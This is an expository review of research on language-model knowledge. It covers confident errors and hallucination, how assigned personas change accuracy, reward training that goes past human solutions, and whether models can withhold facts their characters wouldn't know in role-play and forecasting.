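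Models are sometimes confident in a wrong answer even when they know the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Alice-Bob prompt and another in which a child asks for help with a school project. It measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and how much the meaning varied between sampled answers. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10 and 40 per cent of these errors fell on the certain side. Chat training made Mistral more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat model's had at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B did no better than the 9B version.

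The confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they aren't just random. In *HACK*, methods that relied on the model's certainty often missed these errors, while probes on its internal activity caught more. The network's activity can therefore help detect an error that the probabilities of its answers don't reveal.

### What makes an invented answer more likely

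Language models make up answers to some kinds of question more often than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects. They asked 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the head of a company. Since the subjects don't exist, the only correct response was to abstain.

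For each relation, Lu and colleagues used real facts to test whether one simple rule could turn the network's representation of a subject, s, into its representation of the answer, o:

predicted o = Ws + b

The rule uses the same matrix W and vector b for every subject. Its score measures how much closer its predictions came to the right answers than the subject representations already were. It scored 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.92 for a star's constellation, but 0.62 for a company's chief executive. The models invented answers more often when the rule scored higher, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

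Lu and colleagues suggest that a rule that works for any subject also produces a plausible answer for one that doesn't exist. For example, a model placed the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States. Without such a rule, the model has less basis for an answer and may be more likely to abstain. The evidence is correlational, and relations that fit the rule may also have fewer possible answers, which would make guessing easier. The correlation held after controls for the number of possible answers and for how real the names sounded, but these controls don't fully separate the explanations. The prompt also asked for a single short phrase, which encourages guessing, as the request for a day and month did in the birthday test.

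Willingness to make things up can also be a trait of the character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues instructed two open chat models either to make facts up or to admit what they didn't know. They asked the same questions under both kinds of instruction and took the difference in average internal activity between the two sets of answers. Adding this difference, the "hallucination" direction, to a model's activity made it invent more. Fine-tuning on flawed answers could also shift a model along this direction, and models that shifted further tended to invent more. Because the questions stayed the same, the direction mainly reflects how willing the speaker is to make things up. Training could therefore make a model guess more without weakening the signal that a name is unfamiliar.

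## How accuracy changes when a model is given a character

If a model's answers depend on what the speaker would know, they should get worse when the speaker is less competent, even if the model could do better. Two experiments from 2021 found signs of this in models trained only to predict text. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly by assigning chat models a character and counting their correct answers.

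### Early evidence from buggy code and popular misconceptions

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI tested whether Codex, a model it had trained further on public Python code, would match the quality of the code it was continuing. The researchers gave Codex 158 short programming problems, each with automatic tests for checking solutions. Before each problem, they placed three other problems with correct solutions, three with subtly wrong solutions, or nothing. The wrong solutions had common faults, such as a count that was off by one, and often ran without an error message.

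Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex could evidently do better, because it did so after correct examples. The developers concluded that it was continuing each file in the way its training data suggested, whether or not this helped the user. The gap grew with model size, although *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples.

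Codex's developers thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had confused the model by being unfamiliar, since public code is full of such bugs. But later work suggests that models can fail on buggy code for reasons other than imitation. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four small models had to finish half-written functions. They solved 41 to 55 per cent of the problems when the opening was sound, and 0.5 to 3 per cent when it contained a bug. They often wrote the same ending in both cases, which looks more like overlooking a small change than like imitating a careless programmer. Memory may also play a part, because according to *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), the training data often includes both the faulty and the corrected version of a program, and GPT-3.5 reproduced one such fault when asked to complete the code. The drop after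 buggy code has appeared in several older models, but it is no longer clear evidence of imitation.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, using 817 questions. GPT-3 with the Professor Smith prompt answered 58 per cent truthfully, the best result of any model tested, while a person with internet access answered 94 per cent truthfully. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute this pattern to larger models being better at predicting web text, including its mistakes.

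The way TruthfulQA's questions were chosen could have exaggerated its finding that larger models answer less truthfully. The researchers tested many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. But larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which the researchers hadn't used to choose questions. And when they kept the form of the questions but removed the misconceptions, larger models did better, as usual.

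The experiment gives less support to the idea that simulating a better speaker brings out a model's hidden knowledge. Changing the prompt affected how truthful GPT-3's answers were, but had no significant effect on the share that were both true and informative. Even with the best prompt, that share was only 21 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the person. When answering as the careful Professor Smith, GPT-3 therefore seems to have avoided falsehoods mainly by committing to an answer less often.

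TruthfulQA is still one of the most cited tests of factual accuracy, according to *HalluLens* (2025). However, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that test questions have got into training data, so a high score today may partly reflect memorized answers. The 2021 results are still good evidence of how models behaved before developers trained them to be accurate assistants.

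### What a label can and cannot change

A user can now name the character directly, for example by writing "You are a mathematician." This sentence contains no mathematics, so, as with Pat the physicist, it can only bring out facts that the network already encodes. Any label, though, could make the model use less of what it encodes. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

accuracy as a persona = (share of answers the network encodes) × (share of those it gives as that persona)

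Suppose a network encodes 80 per cent of the answers to a test and gives 95 per cent of those as the default Assistant, so it scores 76 per cent. An expert persona that gave every encoded answer would add only 4 points, while a persona that gave half of them would lose 36. On this account, expert labels should bring small gains at best, and other labels could greatly reduce accuracy.

The limit is less strict for problems that take several steps, because a label may lead a model to write out more of its working, and the model may then solve a problem it couldn't have solved by answering immediately. Questions that require only recall are therefore a better test.

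*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tries to explain why earlier studies of personas reached conflicting results. One study it cites found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. Another, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), found that demographic personas can introduce hidden biases into a model's reasoning. Demographic group has no bearing on the answer to a maths problem, so if a demographic persona changes a model's accuracy, it must be changing how the network uses the information it encodes.

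### Expert personas in the PRISM study

In a paper often called PRISM, after a training method it proposes, Hu and colleagues tested six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote twelve personas, each in three lengths of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. Eight were experts in fields such as maths, coding and the humanities, and the other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. The shortest maths persona was "You are a mathematician", while the longest also listed branches of mathematics and told the model to double-check every step.

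The test of recall was the full set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with the shortest personas and 66.3 per cent with the longest. The drop appeared in all four groups of subjects.

The loss in accuracy varied greatly between models. The table shows MMLU accuracy for five of them. For the matched persona, Hu and colleagues used a science expert for science questions, a humanities scholar for the humanities, and the helpful assistant for the remaining subjects.

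| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

No model became more accurate when given a persona. The matched persona did better than the average one in two models, worse in two and the same in one. If the models were using the knowledge each character should have, a science expert would do better on science questions than a professional writer or a storyteller. The results show little sign of this, so most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from adding any persona.

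Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in eight categories. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the scores for extracting information (+0.65), science (+0.60) and reasoning (+0.40), and also helped with writing and role-play. They lowered the scores for coding (−0.65), the humanities (−0.20) and maths (−0.10). Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with tasks that depend on style, format and following the user's intent, and hurt tasks that depend on knowledge or exact logic from the first stage of training.

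This division is plausible but not clear-cut. Science questions require many facts, yet their scores rose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the science expert organised its answers in a way the grader rated highly. Each category has only ten conversations, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. In Mistral-7B, matched personas lowered the scores in all eight categories, including writing and role-play. The losses in coding, maths and the humanities are more consistent, appearing in Mistral, Qwen and Llama.

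In one maths problem, Mistral had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. When playing a mathematician, it counted nine such outcomes. Ignorance doesn't explain this odd error, since the network could evidently solve the problem, and so could a mathematician.

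The losses are also avoidable. The PRISM method trains a small add-on to produce the better persona answers without a persona prompt, and a switch that controls when the model uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for only about 6 per cent of MMLU questions. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7 per cent, and the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

### Expert advice, Igbo culture and effects that don't carry over

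*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (May 2026) found almost no change in accuracy when a model was given a role. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question four times: once without a role, once as a general expert in the field, and twice as one of 38 specialists, chosen by a different method each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

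| | No role | General expert | Specialist chosen with a language model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |

The specialist characters' answers looked more expert than the plain model's, but they were harder to read and no more accurate. The specialists did slightly better on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where caution is useful, but worse at explaining concepts. A model judged accuracy without comparing the answers to known ones, so the scores could miss small errors.

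In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested personas with a closer connection to the subject. They wrote 296 four-choice questions, in English and Igbo, about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. Eight models answered them without a persona and as ten people, such as a professor, a widow or a teenage boy from one of two Nigerian states.

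Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 8.1 points for the widow persona to 12.8 for the professor. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained for African languages, started at 93.2 per cent and lost 5 to 6 points with every persona. GPT-4o mini gained 1.6 points, and GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points.

Uzor and colleagues argue that the personas prompted Llama to answer more carefully, because a persona can't supply missing cultural knowledge. If so, the Llama result is not an exception to the limit on what a label can add. The small difference between the personas supports their explanation. So does the small difference between the two states, which never exceeded 0.6 points, although the questions had the same right answers for both states and so were unlikely to reveal local knowledge.

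A correct answer to a four-option question is also weak evidence that a model encodes the fact. On 59 of the questions, GPT-4o mini without personas chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time, but an Igbo linguist rated only 2.3 per cent of its written explanations fully correct. The personas may therefore have helped Llama rule out implausible options. Uzor and colleagues did not test whether personas improved the written explanations.

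With effects this uneven, a result from one model may be a poor guide to another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this for opinions, decisions and social judgements. They took prompts that were identical except for one detail of the persona, such as a high or a low tolerance for risk, and measured how this changed the model's preference between answers A and B:

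effect = log(P(A) / P(B)) with the first detail − log(P(A) / P(B)) with the second

Zhou and colleagues did this for 57 attributes in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and a post-trained version. For each pair, they estimated how much post-training had strengthened or weakened each effect, then used these estimates to predict what post-training would do in another pair. The simplest alternative, assuming that post-training multiplies every effect by the same number, predicted better than the transferred estimates in 40 of the 42 combinations. When the transferred estimates were allowed to adjust more to the new model, they were no longer clearly worse, but they still gave no clear benefit.

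Zhou and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, which might behave differently. But their results are a reason not to expect the losses in the PRISM study to be the same size in a newer model, or in the same model with a differently worded persona.

### Distraction, changes of format and the character itself

Any persona adds text to the prompt, and that text could distract the model. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Their methods for preventing this worked only in the largest models. In their tests, expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, a better result than in the PRISM study.

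Distraction could explain why longer personas lowered MMLU scores more. But a label of about five tokens lowered scores by 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the longest personas, so length can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recall. They didn't compare the personas with neutral text of the same length, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

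Part of the loss may come from replacing a model's default instructions. When Hu and colleagues removed Llama-3.1-8B's default instructions and added no persona, its MMLU score fell from 68.4 to 64.0 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.4 points in the same test.

Changes of format can also look like a loss of knowledge. Llama's score on the social sciences fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent with a matched persona, which is below the 25 per cent that random guessing should give. The matched persona was the helpful assistant, a character very like the one Llama normally plays. Hu and colleagues scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. If a persona makes the model favour one letter, or makes it more likely to begin with a sentence than a letter, this comparison may be a poor measure of what the model knows.

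In the Igbo study, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy appeared to fall by 8.5 points with personas. But about 60 per cent of its multiple-choice replies were empty because it had used up its token limit on private reasoning, and Uzor and colleagues counted these as wrong. When the model answered, it was right 97 per cent of the time, so they draw no conclusion about its cultural knowledge.

The character itself may matter more for mathematical reasoning than for recall. In Simhi and colleagues' recall tests, casting the model as a weak student raised the error rate by at most about three points. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama and Gemma models on maths problems without a persona and in the roles of four kinds of maths expert, a kindergartener and a carpenter. A maths expert often did best. This would be expected if models match their character's competence, but playing an expert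 may also simply lead them to write out more steps.

These studies support only part of the predicted asymmetry. Personas can lower accuracy a great deal, and expert labels rarely raise it much, but there is little evidence that the losses on factual questions depend on what the character would know. A better test would use questions the network can answer as the default Assistant, keep prompt length and format constant, and vary only how much the character is supposed to know.

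### The supposed limit at human knowledge

A model trained only to predict human text can know more than any one person, because it learns from chemists as well as historians. But when nobody has solved a problem, the model has no solution to imitate, and the most probable continuation may be a failed attempt.

The teams behind the two 2021 experiments had already suggested a way around this. Lin and colleagues recommended training models towards goals other than imitating web text. The Codex developers observed that most people find it hard to write code without bugs, and suggested using automatic tests to reward a model for correct code. These rewards depend on whether an answer is right, so the model doesn't need a person's solution to copy.

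Oh and colleagues show that such rewards can also weaken a persona's influence on accuracy. They trained copies of one model on school maths problems, then tested them on harder problems with 16 personas. The table shows accuracy with the worst persona, with the best, and on average across all 16.

| Further training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% |
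| Example answers | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% |
| Rewards for right answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| The same rewards, with varied personas during training | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% |

Training on example answers narrowed the accuracy gap between personas, but mainly by making the best ones less accurate. Training with rewards raised accuracy for both the worst and the best persona, and varying the personas during training helped the worst one most. The rewards don't depend on whether the model stays in character, so this training may weaken its acting. When Oh and colleagues asked models to play a kindergartener, a judging model more often chose Llama 3.1 8B's performance over that of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model trained with such rewards.

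They explain the effect on accuracy with a formula. Let μ be the chance that the model solves a problem as a given persona before training. If training with that persona finds the best balance between earning rewards and staying close to the original model, then

accuracy after training = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

The number k is above 1, and is larger when training allows the model to change more. With k = 20, a persona that solved a problem 5 per cent of the time before training will solve it 51 per cent of the time afterwards, and one that started at 50 per cent will reach 95 per cent. Weak personas therefore catch up, unless μ is zero, in which case accuracy stays at zero because there are no right answers to reward.

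Because this formula does not refer to what people know, an answer can earn a reward even if no person has ever written it, as long as the model sometimes finds it and something can check it. The model may also combine skills it learned on easier problems to get better at ones it could never solve before, which the formula for a single problem leaves out.

Reward-based training has taken models beyond human knowledge in some fields, most clearly in mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space without stretching distances beyond a fixed factor. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than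 the one containing only zero, and Claude constructed an operator that doesn't.

The five-page argument passed a computer check, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable proof and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude model, and its researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

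Other results from 2026 went beyond what people had worked out. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) writes that he had heard well-informed people argue that language models were close to a ceiling and would never do impressive work in physics. He challenged AI companies to complete a calculation in theoretical physics, and Claude completed it about a month later.

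Imitation alone can't explain these answers, because nobody had them for Claude to copy. The answers don't show how much came from rewards and how much from long reasoning or repeated attempts. They also depend on problems that can be solved from what the model already knows. The year a small town's library opened can't be worked out from other facts, so if it was missing from the training text, the model can still only guess or look it up.

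## Whether models can hold back what a character would not know

The persona experiments gave little sign that a model's loss of accuracy on factual questions depends on what its character would know. A more direct test is to give the model a fact that the character can't know and check whether it appears in the character's reply. If answers came from the character's knowledge, the fact would never appear.

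### A secret overheard in Spanish

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this with scenes like those in a video game. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. Gemma-4-31B, playing the character, replied that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

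In such games, the software keeps a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. It sends this record to a language model, which then speaks as one character. The leak is possible because the model receives both the Spanish sentence and the information that its character can't understand it. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less.

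A character might also name the right place by luck. To subtract lucky guesses, Zhang wrote 480 short scenes and gave each one a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one scene a man called Alex says that the glove is in the church, and in its twin he says that the broom is in the stairwell. A reply counts as using a fact if it names the object or the place. Then

net use = (share of replies that name their own scene's fact) − (share that name the twin's fact)

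A model that ignored Alex but often guessed "church" would guess it equally often in both versions, so the guesses would cancel out. Net use reaches 100 percentage points only if every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the twin's. Zhang also wrote versions in which the character could hear and understand the speech, because otherwise a model that never repeated anything would look perfect.

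Zhang tested eleven open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters each. Net use was 67 points for speech in a language not on the character's list, and 72 points for English speech that the record marked as inaudible. Every model scored at least 45 in both cases. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3 per cent of replies contained the fact.

Models used the secret even when the companion didn't ask for it. For foreign speech, net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

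### Stating a boundary and keeping it

Most of the models could identify what the character perceived. Zhang showed them the same scenes and asked, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87 per cent of scenes. The other, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character understood. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes where models answered correctly, so misreading the record doesn't explain the leak. Two other models often misread the mark for inaudible speech.

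Qwen3.5-9B contradicted itself in the scene about the glove. As an evaluator, it answered "No" when asked whether a volunteer called Mira Sen had heard Alex. When playing Mira, it said she had heard Alex mention that the glove was in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". Another character claimed not to understand the speakers but repeated part of what they said in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

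The result also held for other kinds of secret in further scenes with invented characters. Net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for actions the character couldn't see and 72 for private messages. The secrets also affected what characters did. When four models had to choose which of two places to search, switching the hidden fact from one place to the other changed how often they chose a given place by 49 to 63 points.

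Most of the proprietary models held back what the character would not know. Zhang ran them at the lowest reasoning setting available and asked only what the speakers had said, the question that produced the most leaks in the open models. The table shows net use in percentage points, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, for comparison.

| Model | Speech in an unlisted language | Inaudible speech |
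|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |

In about 99 per cent of replies, all six proprietary models repeated speech that the character could understand, so they weren't just staying silent. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for foreign speech fell from 26 to 3 points at a high reasoning setting. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked about as much as the small models.

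### How much depends on the layout

Gemma-4-31B's leakage of speech the character had not heard measured 51 points in Zhang's first set of scenes but only 4 in the second, although the boundary of the character's knowledge was the same. To find out why, Zhang moved features of the first format into the second, one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. Layout mattered less for Qwen3.8-27B, but changing the description of the character raised its net use from 9 to 68. Both effects recurred in 96 new scenes.

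Two of the proprietary models were also sensitive to the format. When all the features were changed together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1. A good score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model will withhold information in another.

Most of the leak remained when Zhang added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. Net use fell by about 20 points, from 82 for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech. This suggests that the models weren't leaking only because the prompt told them to use the scene in their reply. Letting the models reason before they replied made no difference on average for foreign speech. It lowered net use by 8.5 points for unheard speech, almost entirely because of one model.

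Zhang suggests that models pick up the habit from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what a character failed to notice, so a model trained on them would learn to continue scenes from an all-knowing narrator's viewpoint. Zhang cites the finding that models writing the character's line as the scene's author leaked only 6 points less than models playing the character. The two tasks produce similar behaviour, but Zhang didn't examine the models' training or internal activity, so the cause is still a guess.

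The knowledge that a network attributes to a character can change with the task and even with the layout of the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions treat Mira as not knowing where the glove is when the model answers as an evaluator, but as knowing when it writes her line. These results complicate the idea that a network works out what a speaker knows and then writes from that knowledge.

The mistakes also tend to give characters too much knowledge, which makes it less likely that open models often lose facts just because a character would lack them. This fits the small effect that Simhi and colleagues found when they cast models as a weak student.

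### Filters on what the character sees

If a model writes from everything in its prompt, one remedy is to put less in the prompt. Zhang first had the models do the filtering, asking them to list what the character could perceive and understand and then answer from the list. This cut net use of the secret by 65 per cent in the first set of scenes, but it worked well only in models that kept the secret out of the list. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91 per cent of its lists for scenes with foreign speech.

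A model can also filter out too much. In another version, Qwen3.8-27B replaced a Japanese sentence with a statement that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character understood the language, so the character never passed on information it should have had.

The successful method had the game software build the character's view before the model received anything. The software passed on every event the character could perceive and replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the open-weight models, average net use of hidden information fell from 61 points to zero, while use of permitted information stayed almost the same. Deleting the hidden events also stopped the leak, but characters then reported the observable part of an event in only 32 per cent of replies, compared with 100 per cent when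 the software supplied the character's view.

This filter depends on an accurate record of what each character can perceive, which a game may have but an ordinary conversation doesn't. Zhang's scenes were also short, with one secret each. In a long story, the filter would have many more chances to let through information it should block, for example when one character repeats a secret to another.

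### Characters fixed at a point in time

Filtering the prompt doesn't remove facts stored in the model's weights. If a model has learned the whole Harry Potter series, its weights still contain the fact of whom Harry marries, whichever year of his life it is portraying.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested models on this problem with 14 characters from four series of novels. Each prompt placed a character at a particular moment and told the model not to mention anything later. The main comparison used a sample of 600 of the 10,895 questions. GPT-4o handled only 46 per cent of questions about the character's future correctly, and no standard prompting method raised any model above 51 per cent. Many of these questions described the future event themselves, for instance by asking a first-year Harry how he felt when he took the flying car to school. In some failures, the model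 may therefore have been going along with the question rather than revealing what it had learned.

Ahn and colleagues added a separate step in which the model first decided whether an event lay in the character's past or future. If it lay in the future, they added a warning to the prompt. GPT-4o's score on questions about future events rose sharply, to 94.5 per cent. Its score on past events that the character had witnessed fell from 90 to 83 per cent, because the first step sometimes misclassified them as future events.

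*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a model recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it stays within them, as Zhang did for facts in the prompt. It used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. A model playing Shakespeare should answer "No" when asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. When asked in a separate conversation who taught her chess, it should choose "I cannot answer that question" from five options. The last two columns below show how often a model passed the first test but failed the second. One column covers questions about modern things such as smartphones, and the other covers questions about real or fictional people outside the character's world.

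| Model | Recognises the boundary | Declines to answer | Gap, modern things | Gap, outside people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

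The newer proprietary models have almost closed the gap for modern things but not for people the character would not know. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The form of the questions may also matter. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is about the character's own life, while the question about Beth Harmon looks like ordinary trivia, which chat models have had much practice answering.

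A model can fail this test without leaking its own knowledge. GPT-5.5 chose the true answer 519 times after denying that the character knew the person, and in 510 of those cases it also gave the fact when playing that person. GPT-4o chose the true answer in only 60 of its roughly 570 failures of this kind. In the rest it picked a wrong option, so when playing Shakespeare it mostly made up an answer. The prompt asked for the answer the character would most likely give, and a person who has never heard of Beth Harmon might well guess.

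Asking first whether the character knew the person had a large effect here as well. GPT-4o declined 80.6 per cent of the follow-up questions about outside people after just answering, in the same conversation, that the character didn't know the person, compared with 10.4 per cent otherwise. Han and colleagues point out that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous reply.

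A model also has to identify where the character's knowledge ends. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about US presidents as 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18.7 per cent of questions about presidents after the character's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9.6 per cent. Some replies contained both an abstention and an answer. For example, Llama, playing Marie Curie, wrote that she didn't know who the 46th president was, then that she had asked her husband and the answer was Joe Biden.

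Abstention rose gradually over the years around a figure's death instead of jumping at the date of death. Llama gave the correct year of death for 91 per cent of the figures when asked normally, but for 84 per cent when playing them. Telling it the correct year of death and instructing it to compare dates raised abstention for dates after the death by 75.5 points, but lowered the accuracy of the answers it gave by 6.5 points. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some users would want a long-dead character to discuss current events, and their basic prompt didn't rule this out.

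Models don't always answer correctly even about facts the prompt gives them about the character. In *Know Thyself*, Bhat, Shukla and Karande (2025) gave models detailed profiles and asked questions that required them to recall or reason about the persona's name, age and gender. GPT-4o was right 75 per cent of the time with a basic prompt and 82 per cent with the best of four prompting methods.

### Pretending not to know the outcome

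Researchers would like to test models' forecasting on past events instead of waiting years for new ones. Such a test is fair only if the model can ignore what it knows about events after the forecast date, including the outcome.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that an instruction to ignore later knowledge works much better for direct questions than for indirect ones. Three models changed their answers as instructed on about 82.5 per cent of questions that asked for a later fact directly, but on 19.2 per cent of those where the later fact only influenced the answer. In one indirect question, a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. Models trained to reason did better on indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 70 per cent. A follow-up,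 *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), proposes prompts based on recall to strengthen the instruction.

Forecasts can reveal smaller leaks, because a model may shift its probability towards the true outcome without stating it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models for the probability p that an event would happen, and scored each forecast with

Brier score = (p − y)²

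where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If this had worked, the models would have done no better on events in their training data than on events after it. The instruction removed only 48 per cent of that advantage.

The later events might have been harder to predict. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on events after both models' training data ended.

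The reasoning-trained models had a larger remaining advantage than the others, even though 98.8 per cent of their written explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. The apparent conflict with the Olympics result may arise because the two studies measured different things. A model can reason its way to "2020" when it has to choose between two dates, and an outcome it remembers can still shift its probability estimates in the right direction.

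### Simulated people who know too much

The same problem affects simulations of ordinary people, which companies use to test chatbots and social scientists use in place of survey respondents. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a realistic level of ignorance as one of the hardest human traits to reproduce. Networks learn from encyclopedias and textbooks, and specifying a persona's age or education does little to keep that knowledge out of their answers. A simulated pupil may therefore solve a problem that a real pupil could not. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes and wrong methods, but usually at a lower rate than people do.

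Chat models also tend to mention whatever is in their prompt. In a travel-planning task, each customer had a private list of preferences. When the travel assistant opened with a greeting, the human customer and a base model replied with small talk, while a chat model immediately asked for places that were safe from COVID and had outdoor seating. On average, chat models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. This shows a similar difficulty in leaving available information unused, although it isn't a leak, because the customers were allowed to reveal their preferences.

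Kang and colleagues propose having a second model decide whether a simulated person would know something. A base model would write the person's reply, and a chat model acting as supervisor would estimate the probability that someone with that background would know the fact or method in it. If the estimate were 30 per cent, the supervisor would accept the reply 30 per cent of the time and otherwise ask the base model to try again without that fact or method. Over many simulated people, the share who knew it should then match the estimate.

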